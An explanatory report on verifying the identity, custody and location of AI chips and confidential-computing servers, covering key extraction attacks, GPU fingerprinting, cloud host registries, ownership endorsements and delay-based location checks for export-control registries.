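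The makers don't promise to stop attackers who have physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that this type of attack is out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD plans no mitigation. According to the Ritual essay, Intel cannot fix the weakness with an update, so it will last as long as the processors do. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's protection is meant to cover "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes released in December 2025 for a different problem that also requires physical access to exploit.

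This is a reasonable boundary for a company that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre and worries about other tenants. It suits an AI registry less well, because the person with physical access is often the one whose honesty the registry is meant to check. Smugglers who can store thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse can also get the $1,000 and private space needed for a physical attack.

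A signature shows that the signer knows the key, so it is evidence that the chip is present only while nobody else knows the key. A supplier that has copied a GPU's key could put it in a cheap computer, leave that computer in the data centre to answer challenges, and sell the GPU. The ledger's method of catching duplicates might not help, since it relies on both copies answering challenges, and the GPU's new owner has no reason to do so. Nvidia could revoke the certificate, but only after somebody noticed the theft, and the genuine chip would then lose its identity too.

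Every chip has its own key, so the damage from recovering one is limited. But at 15 minutes per machine, one person could recover keys from 1,000 servers in 250 hours, or about six working weeks. The keys recovered so far came from server processors, and getting one out of a GPU may be harder.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

No factory can make two chips exactly alike, because transistors and wires vary slightly. The same circuit may be a little faster on one chip than on another from the same production line. Measuring these differences can give a chip a fingerprint. *CPU-Auth* (2026) gives two requirements for a fingerprint, uniqueness and stability. Uniqueness depends on how likely two different devices are to get the same fingerprint, and stability is how well the fingerprint withstands the passage of time and deliberate attempts to change it.

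Early interest came from people studying online tracking. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could tell apart computers with identical hardware and software by timing their GPUs as they drew points. Each drawing gave one part of the GPU a slow calculation and the rest easy work, so the total time showed how fast that part was. In a test with more than 2,500 devices, adding this fingerprint to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could track a device by up to 67%. Laor and colleagues saw this as a threat to privacy, but a registry of AI chips could use the same effect to tell individual chips apart.

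*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in arithmetic as a fingerprint. These vary between GPU models but not between two GPUs of the same model, so the fingerprint can reveal that a supplier has switched to a cheaper kind of GPU, but not that it has replaced one chip with another of the same kind.

### Tee and Happel's experiment

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using fingerprints instead of stored keys. The fingerprints are meant to identify which chip is replying when someone estimates a chip's location from the delay of its reply, but any registry could use the method. In the registration phase, before a chip is sold, its maker or a registrar runs a fingerprinting program on it and records the results. In the verification phase, a trusted server asks the chip to run the program again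 and compares the new result with the record.

If a chip had a single fixed fingerprint, its owner could save it and send it again after moving the chip. Tee and Happel's program therefore takes a number called a seed, and each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. The registrar records fingerprints for many secret seeds and later uses each seed only once.

The fingerprint comes from a race. A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel, each of which can run many threads, or sequences of instructions. In each round the program does the following:

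1. It uses the seed to choose one thread on each small processor and a random delay for that thread.
2. After its delay, each thread tries to add one to a counter that all of them share.
3. The counter accepts only one addition at a time, so the value that a thread reads there records its place in the order of arrival.

Small physical differences affect which of the chip's small processors arrives first in a race. The program repeats the race over many rounds, resynchronizing the processors at intervals, and joins the results into a long list of numbers that serves as the chip's fingerprint. Tee and Happel adapted the race from earlier work by Hohentanner and colleagues and refined it by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish the inner workings of its chips.

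Two runs on the same chip rarely give exactly the same list, so the server needs a measure of how far apart two lists are. Tee and Happel take the difference at each position, ignore its sign, and add up the results. In a much shortened example, suppose chip A's registered fingerprint is (3, 1, 2, 4) and chip B's is (1, 4, 2, 3). A new run gives (3, 2, 1, 4). Its distance from A is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and its distance from B is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the server attributes the run to chip A.

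For the test, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registration record and the other two as later checks. The server matched each new fingerprint to the closest registered one, and the results were averaged over the possible ways of dividing the runs.

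| Fingerprints used for each check | Correct chip | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. The second run helps because a chip occasionally produces an unusual fingerprint but seldom does so twice in a row. Despite the perfect score, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints. The protection against saved answers depends on this difference.

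Using seeds can make registration slow, which the small test doesn't show. A registrar who wants to check a chip once a day for five years needs about 1,826 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registration would occupy the chip for almost 12 hours. An owner who wanted to prepare answers in advance would need far longer, as long as the seeds are unpredictable. If seeds are 32 bits long, there are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and running each one once would take 395 years.

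The records also have to stay secret, because each one is the answer to a future challenge, so a shared ledger can't publish them. It could publish their hashes, which would stop the registrar from altering a record unnoticed. But the public couldn't check a new fingerprint against an ordinary hash, because some of the fingerprint's numbers change on every run. Somebody would have to hold the original records and compare new fingerprints with them, and relying parties would have to trust that holder to do so honestly.

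### Would the fingerprint last, and could somebody fake it?

Tee and Happel say that more research is needed before anyone relies on the method. They have not shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, changes in temperature or years of use. They suggest that if the fingerprint drifts, the registrar could model the drift or register each chip under a range of conditions.

Other measurements suggest that a chip's timing pattern may stay stable under heat and load. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each of the 142 small processors on an Nvidia L40 takes to fetch data from the chip's shared memory cache. Two L40s had almost the same average time, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the 142 processors differed enough for a program to tell the chips apart every time.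 After an hour at full load, the pattern had moved by less than 0.4 cycles, whereas the two chips typically differed by about 12 cycles at any given processor.

These were only two chips, and an hour is short compared with a working life of several years. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also found a stable timing pattern under heavy load on two newer Nvidia GPUs. But those two GPUs were different products, so the result does not show that the method can distinguish between chips of the same model.

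Faking a fingerprint is a more serious concern. The scheme fails if an owner can calculate the right answer without the chip, or can speed up the program enough to hide the delay of forwarding the challenge to a chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel have not ruled out either possibility. They think that would take several rounds of attempted attacks, preferably with inside knowledge from the chip makers.

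Alpay and Başaran's measurements show why simulation is a worry. They timed 142 processors fetching from 256 places in the cache, which gives 36,352 combinations. A formula that adds one number for the processor and one for the place to the overall average explains 87% of the variation in these timings, and one more term brings this to 98%. The regularity that makes the pattern easy to recognise could therefore also let a forger who measured a chip once reproduce most of its pattern from under a thousand numbers. Tee and Happel's race may be harder to predict, because it mixes many small delays in an order that depends on the seed, but nobody has published a serious attempt to simulate it.

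As a defence, they suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve. An owner who had learned to fake all the known ones would still not know what the next challenge might require. This seems sensible, although the registrar must also record the chip's fingerprints for every reserve program before releasing it.

### Finding one chip among a million

The hospital normally wants to confirm a claim. When its supplier says that a server contains chip 70512, the hospital compares a new fingerprint with that chip's record only. Identification is a different task, in which someone searches the whole registry for the owner of an unknown chip.

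Suppose the server accepts a match if the distance between two fingerprints is below some limit, and a wrong chip falls below that limit once in 100,000 comparisons. This error rate is excellent for confirmation, because a substitute chip has a 0.001% chance of passing. But a search through a million records makes a million comparisons, so about ten wrong chips will match in addition to the right one. To keep the chance of any false match under 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million, a thousand times stricter.

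More fingerprints would make false matches rarer, and Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers of chips would require them. If errors with different seeds were independent, a wrong chip would match on two seeds only once in ten billion comparisons, and the second fingerprint would take about three more seconds. However, two chips that look alike under one seed may tend to look alike under others, in which case a second fingerprint would reduce false matches less than this calculation suggests.

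Requiring more matches also makes the server reject more genuine chips. If a genuine chip fails one comparison in 100, it will fail at least one of two about 2% of the time. A registry that checks a million chips daily would then raise roughly 20,000 false alarms a day, and staff using the European medicines system quickly learned to work around alarms like these. The registry would have to repeat failed checks before raising an alarm.

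Tee and Happel tested identification among only 24 chips. If each of the 23 wrong chips had the same independent chance of beating the right one, the 98.8% accuracy would imply a chance of about 1 in 1,900 per wrong chip. Accuracy would then fall to about 59% with 1,000 chips and about 0.5% with 10,000. The real decline is probably slower, because the errors seem to come from a few unusually noisy runs rather than a steady risk on every comparison. Even so, the result is not evidence about how well identification would work in a registry of a million chips.

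The test also does not measure how well the method confirms a chip's claimed identity. The server always named the closest registered chip, so it could not report that a chip was unregistered. If a supplier had replaced a registered H200 with an unregistered one, the server would have matched the replacement to some chip in the list. To use the method for confirmation, someone would have to set a maximum distance for a match and report how often that limit accepts the wrong chip and rejects the right one.

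Searches would still be useful when a chip's claimed identity is missing or can't be trusted, for example if police seize servers whose labels are missing and whose software reports invented numbers. Police could search only the chips that owners had reported missing. If there were 5,000 of these, the same error rate of one in 100,000 would produce an average of 0.05 false matches per search. The seized chips would have to work, and someone would have to have registered their fingerprints before they disappeared.

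## How can a registry show that a machine is in trustworthy hands?

A key or a fingerprint can show which machine is answering, but not who has it. A server keeps its identity when somebody moves it from a guarded data centre to a basement, where its owner has the time and privacy to recover its signing key. The hospital therefore also needs to know who physically controls the machine and whether they keep attackers away from it.

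An ordinary attestation doesn't show whether a machine is in trustworthy hands. On Google's machines, it covers the hardware, the firmware and the start-up process, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. Google also publishes its firmware, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual essay, points out that anyone can run that firmware at home and get an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

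This matters less to a company that rents its machines directly from Google, because it has a contract with Google. The hospital has a contract only with its supplier. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the supplier knows where its software runs, but its customers can't confirm it.

A registry also needs an endorsement, a signed statement by an operator or witness that a particular party has custody of a particular machine. Several schemes now offer an endorsement or something close to it, and they differ mainly in who vouches for the machine.

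### Google's host registry

Google offers a check for its confidential virtual machines, which are rented computers that run inside a trusted execution environment. It works on machines with Intel's version of this technology, called TDX. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* goes through it step by step. If the hospital's supplier rented such a machine, the check would go like this:

1. The hospital sends 64 random bytes, and the machine returns a signed attestation that includes them.
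2. The hospital checks the random bytes, the chain of signatures up to Intel's root certificate, and whether Intel has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It compares the hash of the machine's firmware with a value that Google has signed.
4. It takes the platform identifier, a string of 32 characters that is unique to the host, from the processor's certificate and looks it up in Google's public host registry.
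5. It hashes the supplier's project number, zone and instance number together, and compares the result with a field in the attestation called MR_OWNER.

The registry returns a short file that gives the host machine's zone and the time when Google last provisioned and verified the machine's attestation certificates. In Google's example, these are "us-central1" and 11:25 on February 17, 2026.

| Check | What it rules out |
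|---|---|
| Random bytes | An old attestation that the supplier saved and sent again |
| Intel's signatures | A machine without a genuine Intel processor |
| Firmware hash | Altered firmware on a genuine machine |
| Registry lookup | A genuine Intel machine that Google does not list, such as one in a basement |
| MR_OWNER field | An attestation from some other virtual machine on Google's hosts |

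The lookup is the check that helps against stolen keys. Someone who recovers the signing key of a server in a basement can forge the whole attestation, including the firmware hash and the MR_OWNER field. But Intel signed the certificate that contains the platform identifier, so the forger can't substitute a Google machine's identifier, and the lookup finds no record. An attestation forged with a key from one of Google's own servers would pass every check, as would a server that Google sold without deleting its record.

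The hospital also has to get the three numbers in the last step from its supplier. Google's tool reads them from inside the virtual machine, so the supplier can use it but an outsider can't. A contract could list the numbers, as it lists the chips' serial numbers.

The registry has other limits. A registry date in February doesn't show that the server was still in the building in December. The platform identifier belongs to the server's processor, so the hospital has to infer the GPUs' location from that of the server they are attached to. Google Cloud's separate GPU check covers the driver and the chip's firmware, not the location.

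More fundamentally, Google is vouching for itself. It runs the data centre, writes the record and answers the lookup, and no outside party confirms any of it. The check also includes no proof from a transparency log, so a reader wouldn't notice if Google had changed a record. MITRE's *CRAF Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a draft by a US non-profit that does research for the government, separates evidence that customers can get directly from the hardware from evidence that passes through a provider's service. The Intel attestation in Google's check can come directly from the hardware, but the location comes from Google alone.

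Amazon and Microsoft also vouch for their own machines. The Ritual essay describes Amazon's Nitro as the simplest to verify, since a single chain of signatures leads to Amazon, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory as TDX does. Microsoft's certificates show that a machine is in its Azure cloud, but the underlying hardware attestation measures a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's operating system.

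Google's check is easy to adopt. Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for trading on the Ethereum blockchain, has added it to its own verification software. Its users can now check with a single web request whether an attestation comes from a Google host or possibly from "someone's basement". Flashbots would still prefer a method that other hosting companies could use.

### Endorsements that any operator can sign

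Intel has designed such a method, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft specification from July, describes the format. Each endorsement is a small signed file containing one machine's identifier, its owner's name, and the dates between which the endorsement is valid. The name should preferably be an internet domain that the owner controls.

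Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains how an operator would use it. Every processor has a permanent registration number, and the operator keeps a list of the processors it has bought. When a server first starts, it generates a second identifier, which the operator can reset. A manifest signed by Intel ties this second identifier to the processors in the server. If those processors are on the operator's list, the operator signs an endorsement for the resettable identifier. The hospital then only has to check that the endorsed identifier matches the one in the evidence that accompanies every attestation from that server.

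An operator that sells a server resets it first, which gives it a new identifier. The old endorsement is still a valid file, but no machine can produce an attestation that matches it. If the operator resets a server during a repair and keeps it, the permanent processor numbers show that it is still the operator's machine, and the operator can sign a new endorsement.

Intel does not check who owns a server, and it does not sign the endorsements. Anyone with a signing key can issue one, so the owner of a basement server could name himself, or a well-known cloud company, as the owner. Bronk and colleagues therefore require relying parties to decide beforehand, by other means, which signers they trust. They also recommend that the checking software show the names of both the signer and the owner, because a cloud company may sign for a customer who owns the hardware. The hospital would have to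 keep a list of acceptable signers and decide for itself whether to include a hosting company it has never heard of.

Stolen servers are a bigger problem. If a thief doesn't reset the server, it keeps its identifier and the endorsement still matches. The specification has no way to cancel a single endorsement, so the expiry date is the main protection. The specification sets no maximum lifetime for endorsements, and Intel's software uses five years by default. An endorsement issued on June 2, 2026 would then remain valid for a stolen server until June 2031.

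If a server were stolen, Google could delete its record, and the next lookup would fail. An operator that uses POE could revoke the certificate it signed with, but this would cancel every endorsement signed with it, including those for servers that weren't stolen. Bronk and colleagues suggest using separate certificates for separate groups of servers, so that each revocation cancels fewer endorsements. They also recommend short lifetimes, which would help more but require the operator to keep reissuing endorsements for its whole fleet.

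POE is at an early stage. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's support forum in the spring of 2026, announced the first release of an operator tool that extracted the identifiers from a server's files. According to the Ritual essay, Intel has described a later version that would put the endorsement inside the attestation. The essay argues that operators are unlikely to build a system for separate endorsement files if they expect to scrap it soon. It also reports that no equivalent plan was found for AMD's processors.

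### Witnesses from outside the company

An operator may be unwilling to sign, or the hospital may not trust its signature. The Proof of Cloud alliance uses witnesses instead. Secret Labs announced it in October 2025, on the day researchers published the TEE.fail attack on Intel's newer processors. The founding companies, including Phala, Near, Oasis and Nillion, run services on such hardware and agreed to verify the locations of each other's servers.

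zkVerify (2025), a company that joined that December, describes the alliance's first ceremony, which took place at the blockchain conference Devconnect. Members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They prepared scripts in advance to avoid mistakes, sent the machines random challenges, verified the attestations as they arrived, and compared hashes of their results. They also exchanged files for later audits.

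People can do all of this over a network, and zkVerify's list of steps does not include inspecting a server in person. According to zkVerify, the alliance's members also use audits and visits to facilities. *Proof of Cloud*, by iExec, another member, describes the guards and biometric locks that the data centres are supposed to have. The visits are the important part for a claim about custody, because a random challenge shows that a machine is answering now, which the hospital could have found out by itself.

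The Ritual essay lists three levels of assurance in the alliance's specification:

| Level | Method | In use in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People verify that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control | Yes |
| 2 | A second security module ties the attestation to the provider's hardware | No |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | No |

Level 1 takes a lot of work, because someone has to verify each processor separately. At five machines per ceremony, a company with 10,000 servers would need 2,000 ceremonies. The result also goes out of date, since a witness who saw a server in a locked cage in March can't say where it is in June. Level 3 is meant to deal with this.

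To use the results, the hospital would send an attestation to a server that runs the alliance's software. According to Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the software verifies the attestation, extracts the platform identifier (or the chip identifier on an AMD machine), and looks for it in a list of approved machines. If it finds a match, it returns a signed token with the machine's label. By default, only one server signs the token, so the hospital depends on one party to report the witnesses' findings honestly, however many witnesses inspected the machine. Operators can switch on an optional mode in which several servers sign.

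A public log would reduce this dependence, and the alliance promises one in its charter that members can add to but not alter. In December 2025 zkVerify described a registry that anyone could inspect. But the public could not yet query the log when the Ritual essay reviewed the project in mid-2026, so a hospital could not use the log's proofs.

The witnesses are not quite neutral either. They sell services that depend on customers trusting this kind of hardware, and a member that is strict about another's servers may face equally strict checks on its own. Having several witnesses helps only if at least one of them would refuse to sign as a favor to another member. Auditors with no servers of their own would be more convincing, but someone would have to pay them.

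The name "Proof of Cloud" comes from *TEE engineering Part 1* (2024), an earlier post that shares an author with the Ritual essay. It suggested a test that needs neither a witness nor a signature from the operator. A protected program would connect to the cloud company's own website and time the exchange with the processor's internal counter. If the reply came fast enough, the program would have to be in the same data centre as a server that holds the company's secret key. That would be evidence of the machine's location, but an untrustworthy person could still own a machine in that data centre.

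### Tying two signatures to one server

Many servers also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software loaded as the server starts, and can sign those hashes. A cloud company can certify the TPMs in its own data centres. The hospital could then ask for both an attestation that leads back to Intel and a TPM statement that leads back to the cloud company.

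It is hard to confirm that the Intel attestation and the TPM statement come from the same server. Suppose the supplier runs the hospital's virtual machine in a basement and also rents a server from a cloud company. It sends the hospital a genuine Intel attestation from the basement server and a genuine TPM statement from the cloud server. Both signatures are valid, and together the two documents appear to describe one machine in a guarded data centre.

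Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the method that Rezabek and colleagues propose, is meant to prevent this. In its stronger version, the supplier rents a whole server and installs the host software, which the hospital has no reason to trust. The protocol works as follows:

1. When the server starts, the processor measures the host software, including a program that acts as a virtual TPM for the guest machine. The physical TPM records the hashes.
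2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the recorded hashes have approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its Intel attestation.
4. The hospital sends a random number and receives both statements. It checks both chains of certificates, the hash of the key, and whether the start-up measurements that appear in both statements agree.

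If the supplier answers with a TPM statement from another server, the key that signed it doesn't match the hash in the Intel attestation. If the supplier alters the host software to cover this up, the measurements change and the signing key stops working.

Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that two servers with identical software produce identical measurements, so matching measurements alone can't show that there is only one server. Showing this depends on the certified TPM and on the key that only approved software can use. The approved software must therefore not sign on behalf of a machine elsewhere, which is easier to verify if the software's source code is public.

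A weaker version exists for ordinary rented virtual machines, where the cloud company runs both the host software and the virtual TPM. The link between the two statements then depends on the company operating its systems honestly.

Rezabek and colleagues give a mathematical proof of the protocol's security. It compares the protocol with an imaginary machine that always reports its location truthfully, and shows that no observer could tell the two apart. This holds against an attacker who controls all of the host's software and can read, delay or change its messages. However, the proof makes several assumptions about the hardware and the people around it:

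- The cloud company protects its servers from tampering and issues TPM certificates only for its own machines.
- The processor and the TPM are genuine, and nobody compromised them before delivery.
- The company clears sensitive keys from any server that leaves the data centre.
- The attacker knows no hardware flaw that was undiscovered when the system went into use.

The proof shows that the supplier can't use the cloud company's certificate for a server in a basement, but it assumes good custody at the data centre, including that the guards are doing their job.

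The protocol's delay is negligible for a check that runs once an hour. Rezabek and colleagues ran each operation 500 times. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its statement, the Intel attestation took 0.05 seconds on Google's cloud, and comparing the measurements took 0.2 seconds. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. However, a physical TPM took 0.55 seconds, and the Intel attestation took 1.1 seconds on their own server. These figures raise the total to about 1.85 seconds, which is closer to what the set-up with the stronger guarantee would take.

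The bigger obstacle is that few companies sell what the protocol needs. When Rezabek and colleagues compared five cloud providers, only Google fully supported both versions. AMD's current processors lack the registers for matching the two sets of measurements. Arm's design has them, but nobody was selling a chip based on it yet. Flashbots notes that cloud companies may also be reluctant to expose these functions because doing so adds work and reveals details of their systems.

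DCEA also has a problem with copies. If a host starts two virtual machines from the same saved image, both may end up with the same signing key, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Rezabek and colleagues suggest recording every new key in a transparency log or on a blockchain so that a verifier can spot duplicates. A shared ledger would suit this purpose, because the cloud company could otherwise hide its own mistake.

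Rezabek and colleagues suggest using POE and DCEA together. POE identifies the owner of the hardware, while DCEA also checks the software between the hardware and the virtual machine. A dishonest employee could install altered host software on a properly endorsed server and use it to spy on the virtual machine, and POE would not reveal this. In a workshop paper also called *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) think POE may be enough where contracts bind everyone involved, and that DCEA is needed more where the parties don't know or trust each other.

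Both methods rely on the operator's inventory being accurate, so neither detects when an operator lets someone take an endorsed server out of the building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that the server can keep producing valid proofs from its new location until the endorsement expires or the operator updates its records.

### Does this only move trust to the cloud companies?

The first half of the Ritual essay explains why this hardware can't be trusted to protect high-value secrets, especially from a government with power over the cloud company. The second half recommends endorsements from cloud companies. One reader asked whether the message was that the hardware doesn't work and "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS", the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

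The essay's author replied that the attacks require physical access, so evidence that a machine is in a guarded data centre addresses the problem they exposed. The author accepted that this concentrates trust in a few companies, but hopes that POE and the alliance will let smaller hosts take part. Flashbots argues that no new trust is involved, because everyone who uses this hardware in a cloud already relies on the operator not to attack it physically, and an endorsement only identifies that operator.

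This seems right for the hospital. Without an endorsement, it has to trust whoever has the server without knowing who that is. An endorsement lets it refuse a server in someone's basement and insist on one held by a company that would lose a lot of business if its staff were caught attaching probes to a customer's server.

Governments are harder to guard against. In the United States, the authorities can use a national security letter to demand a company's records and forbid it to tell the customer. The Ritual essay reports that they issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. A cloud company under such pressure wouldn't need to open a server, because it controls the host software, the network and the firmware updates. The essay also speculates that chip makers probably keep the root keys of the processors they sell. If so, a government that could compel both companies might get the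 encrypted data from the cloud company and the key from the chip maker.

An endorsement does not protect against this, as the author concedes. At most, the operator's name and the zone help the hospital work out which governments could make such a demand.

Spreading the work over several companies in different countries can help the hospital detect tampering. It can have several operators run the same calculation and compare the results, and one honest operator is enough to expose a difference. But patient records have to stay secret, and each additional operator that can read them increases the risk of a leak. The data can be split so that no operator sees all of it, but according to the essay, the methods for doing this are slow and need a lot of network traffic.

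This concentration is already visible. The Ritual essay looked at the blockchain networks that responded publicly to the 2025 attacks, and all of them either already restricted who could run their machines or began to do so afterwards. Secret Network now admits machines in Microsoft's cloud without manual approval because Microsoft signs for them, while operators elsewhere have to get onto an approved list or win a vote. A small host with excellent physical security is at a disadvantage until relying parties have a reason to accept its signature.

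All of these schemes also work best when the operator is not the one under suspicion. The hospital suspects its supplier, and the cloud company has little to gain from helping the supplier cheat. But if the question is whether the cloud company has secretly sold its servers, its own endorsement is nearly worthless, because it could keep signing for machines it no longer has.

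## Could governments follow AI chips with such a registry?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers evade the rules by buying chips in a permitted country and shipping them to China. To catch them, the government has to know where a chip is after the sale, but the buyer, who could report its location, may be the smuggler. Inspectors can use a registry to identify missing chips, and a timing check can show that a chip is near a permitted place, as long as nobody has copied the chip's key. Neither method helps if a Chinese company rents a chip that stays in Malaysia.

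### What the registry would record

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, writes that a typical registry entry would contain a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, the place or country where it is in use, and other relevant details. To follow resales, the entry would also need the date of each transfer and the names of both parties.

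Mobile phones already have a similar registry. Every phone has a unique number, which the network checks against a list of stolen phones before letting the phone connect. But a phone is of little use without a network, whereas a GPU can run for years without anyone checking its number.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and current end user of each. This power is in both the version introduced in May 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025) and a version that the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The 2025 version would let the Secretary demand information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The 2026 version extends this to anyone involved in designing,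 making, selling, guarding or distributing the exported chips.

Such a record contains what companies declare, so an owner who secretly sells a chip can leave the entry as it is. A location check tests part of the declaration, but it doesn't show who owns the chip. The two fail in different cases:

| What has happened | Record of declared owners | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sends a chip to China and reports nothing | Looks correct | No reply, or a reply that is too slow |
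| Dummies with genuine serial number stickers replace the chips | Looks correct | No reply |
| The owner sells a chip to an unreported buyer in the same city | Looks correct | Looks correct |
| The owner copies the chip's key and sends the chip to China | Looks correct | Looks correct if the copied key stays behind |
| A Chinese company rents the chip over the internet | Looks correct | Looks correct |

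### Measuring distance by delay

A chip could report its position by GPS, but IAPS notes that the signal may not reach inside a data centre and that equipment costing about $200 can fake it. Internet addresses and nearby wifi networks are also easy to manipulate. IAPS therefore prefers measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message from a landmark, a trusted server in a known place.

The message has to travel to the chip and back. If the signal's speed is *v* and the whole exchange takes time *T*, the distance *d* to the chip can't be more than

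*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 km, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A second landmark narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of both.

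The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that whatever answered is nearby. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because cables take detours and networks get congested. A chip 500 km from the landmark might take 8 milliseconds to answer instead of 5, which would raise the upper bound on its distance to 800 km.

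A delay-based location check is more useful in some places than in others. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the city within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a location in China. In Singapore, which is farther from China, almost any reasonable delay would be enough. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the circumstances, and notes that choosing landmark sites is not trivial.

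Some methods estimate a chip's distance more tightly by assuming that signals travel at the usual speed of internet traffic, but a smuggler can exploit this with a private fibre line. If ordinary traffic covers only 50 km per millisecond of round trip, a verifier would place a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds within 500 km. On an uncongested private line, the chip could be 1,000 km away. The strict bound avoids this problem by using the speed of light in fibre. A cautious verifier would instead use the speed of light in air, which is about one and a half times as fast and allows 150 km per millisecond, in case the smuggler has a radio link.

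### Fast replies and slow fingerprints

The formula counts any time the chip spends computing its answer as travel time. Each run in the fingerprint experiment took about 2.9 seconds, which without a correction would allow a distance of 290,000 km, far more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

The verifier could subtract the normal running time, but it would have to know that time very precisely. If the time varies by 1%, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds, or about 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner who made the program run 1% faster could use the time saved to forward the challenge to a chip in China and still answer on schedule.

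A reply based on a secret key can be much faster, because a suitable calculation can take well under a millisecond. But an owner who has copied the key can leave it on a cheap computer near the landmark and move the GPU anywhere.

Doing both checks one after the other doesn't show that the same machine passed both. The cheap computer could answer the fast challenge and forward the slow one to the real GPU abroad, which would produce the right fingerprint. To prevent this, someone would have to develop a fingerprint that takes a few milliseconds, or keys that owners can't extract.

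IAPS accepts that technically advanced adversaries could cheat, but expects the check to deter most others. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At that price, the system would be worthwhile even if it only caught careless smugglers.

### When a chip doesn't answer

Chips that are switched off, broken or in storage can't reply, and some owners keep their machines off the internet for security. Smugglers can keep their chips offline too. A missing reply therefore may or may not be a sign of smuggling, and IAPS treats it as a reason to investigate, especially when a chip that used to report its location stops doing so.

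Missing reports are less useful for detecting smuggling when many legitimate chips are also offline. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and 1% are offline at any time, so inspectors ordinarily have about 1,000 chips not reporting. If smugglers took 500 more, the total would rise to about 1,500, which inspectors might attribute to an unusual number of repairs. But if all 500 came from one warehouse, inspectors would easily notice the pattern.

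The registry's rules could require owners to have each chip respond at least once a month or to show it to an inspector. In the New York smuggling case, none of the alleged dummy servers could have responded. The owner could have said that the servers were idle, but an inspector could then have asked to see a few switched on.

The House Rules Committee text takes a similar approach. Commerce could require companies to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, once they have had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This grace period reduces false alarms but also gives smugglers more time before a report is made. The chip would keep working in China after the report, so the report would mainly help identify the seller and stop the next shipment.

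### What Nvidia can already do

Since December 2025, Nvidia has offered Fleet Intelligence, software that can locate its chips. Nvidia's announcement, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, presented it as optional for customers. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that customers use it to monitor their chips' performance, and that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software can show which country the chips are in.

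On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as a single large AI data centre can hold. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

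According to *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* in the newspaper World Journal, the customer installs a small program on its servers that sends basic information about the GPUs and servers to a cloud platform Nvidia manages. The customer can then give the government evidence of compliance. The system has no GPS receiver or remote off switch. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system estimates location partly from communication delays.

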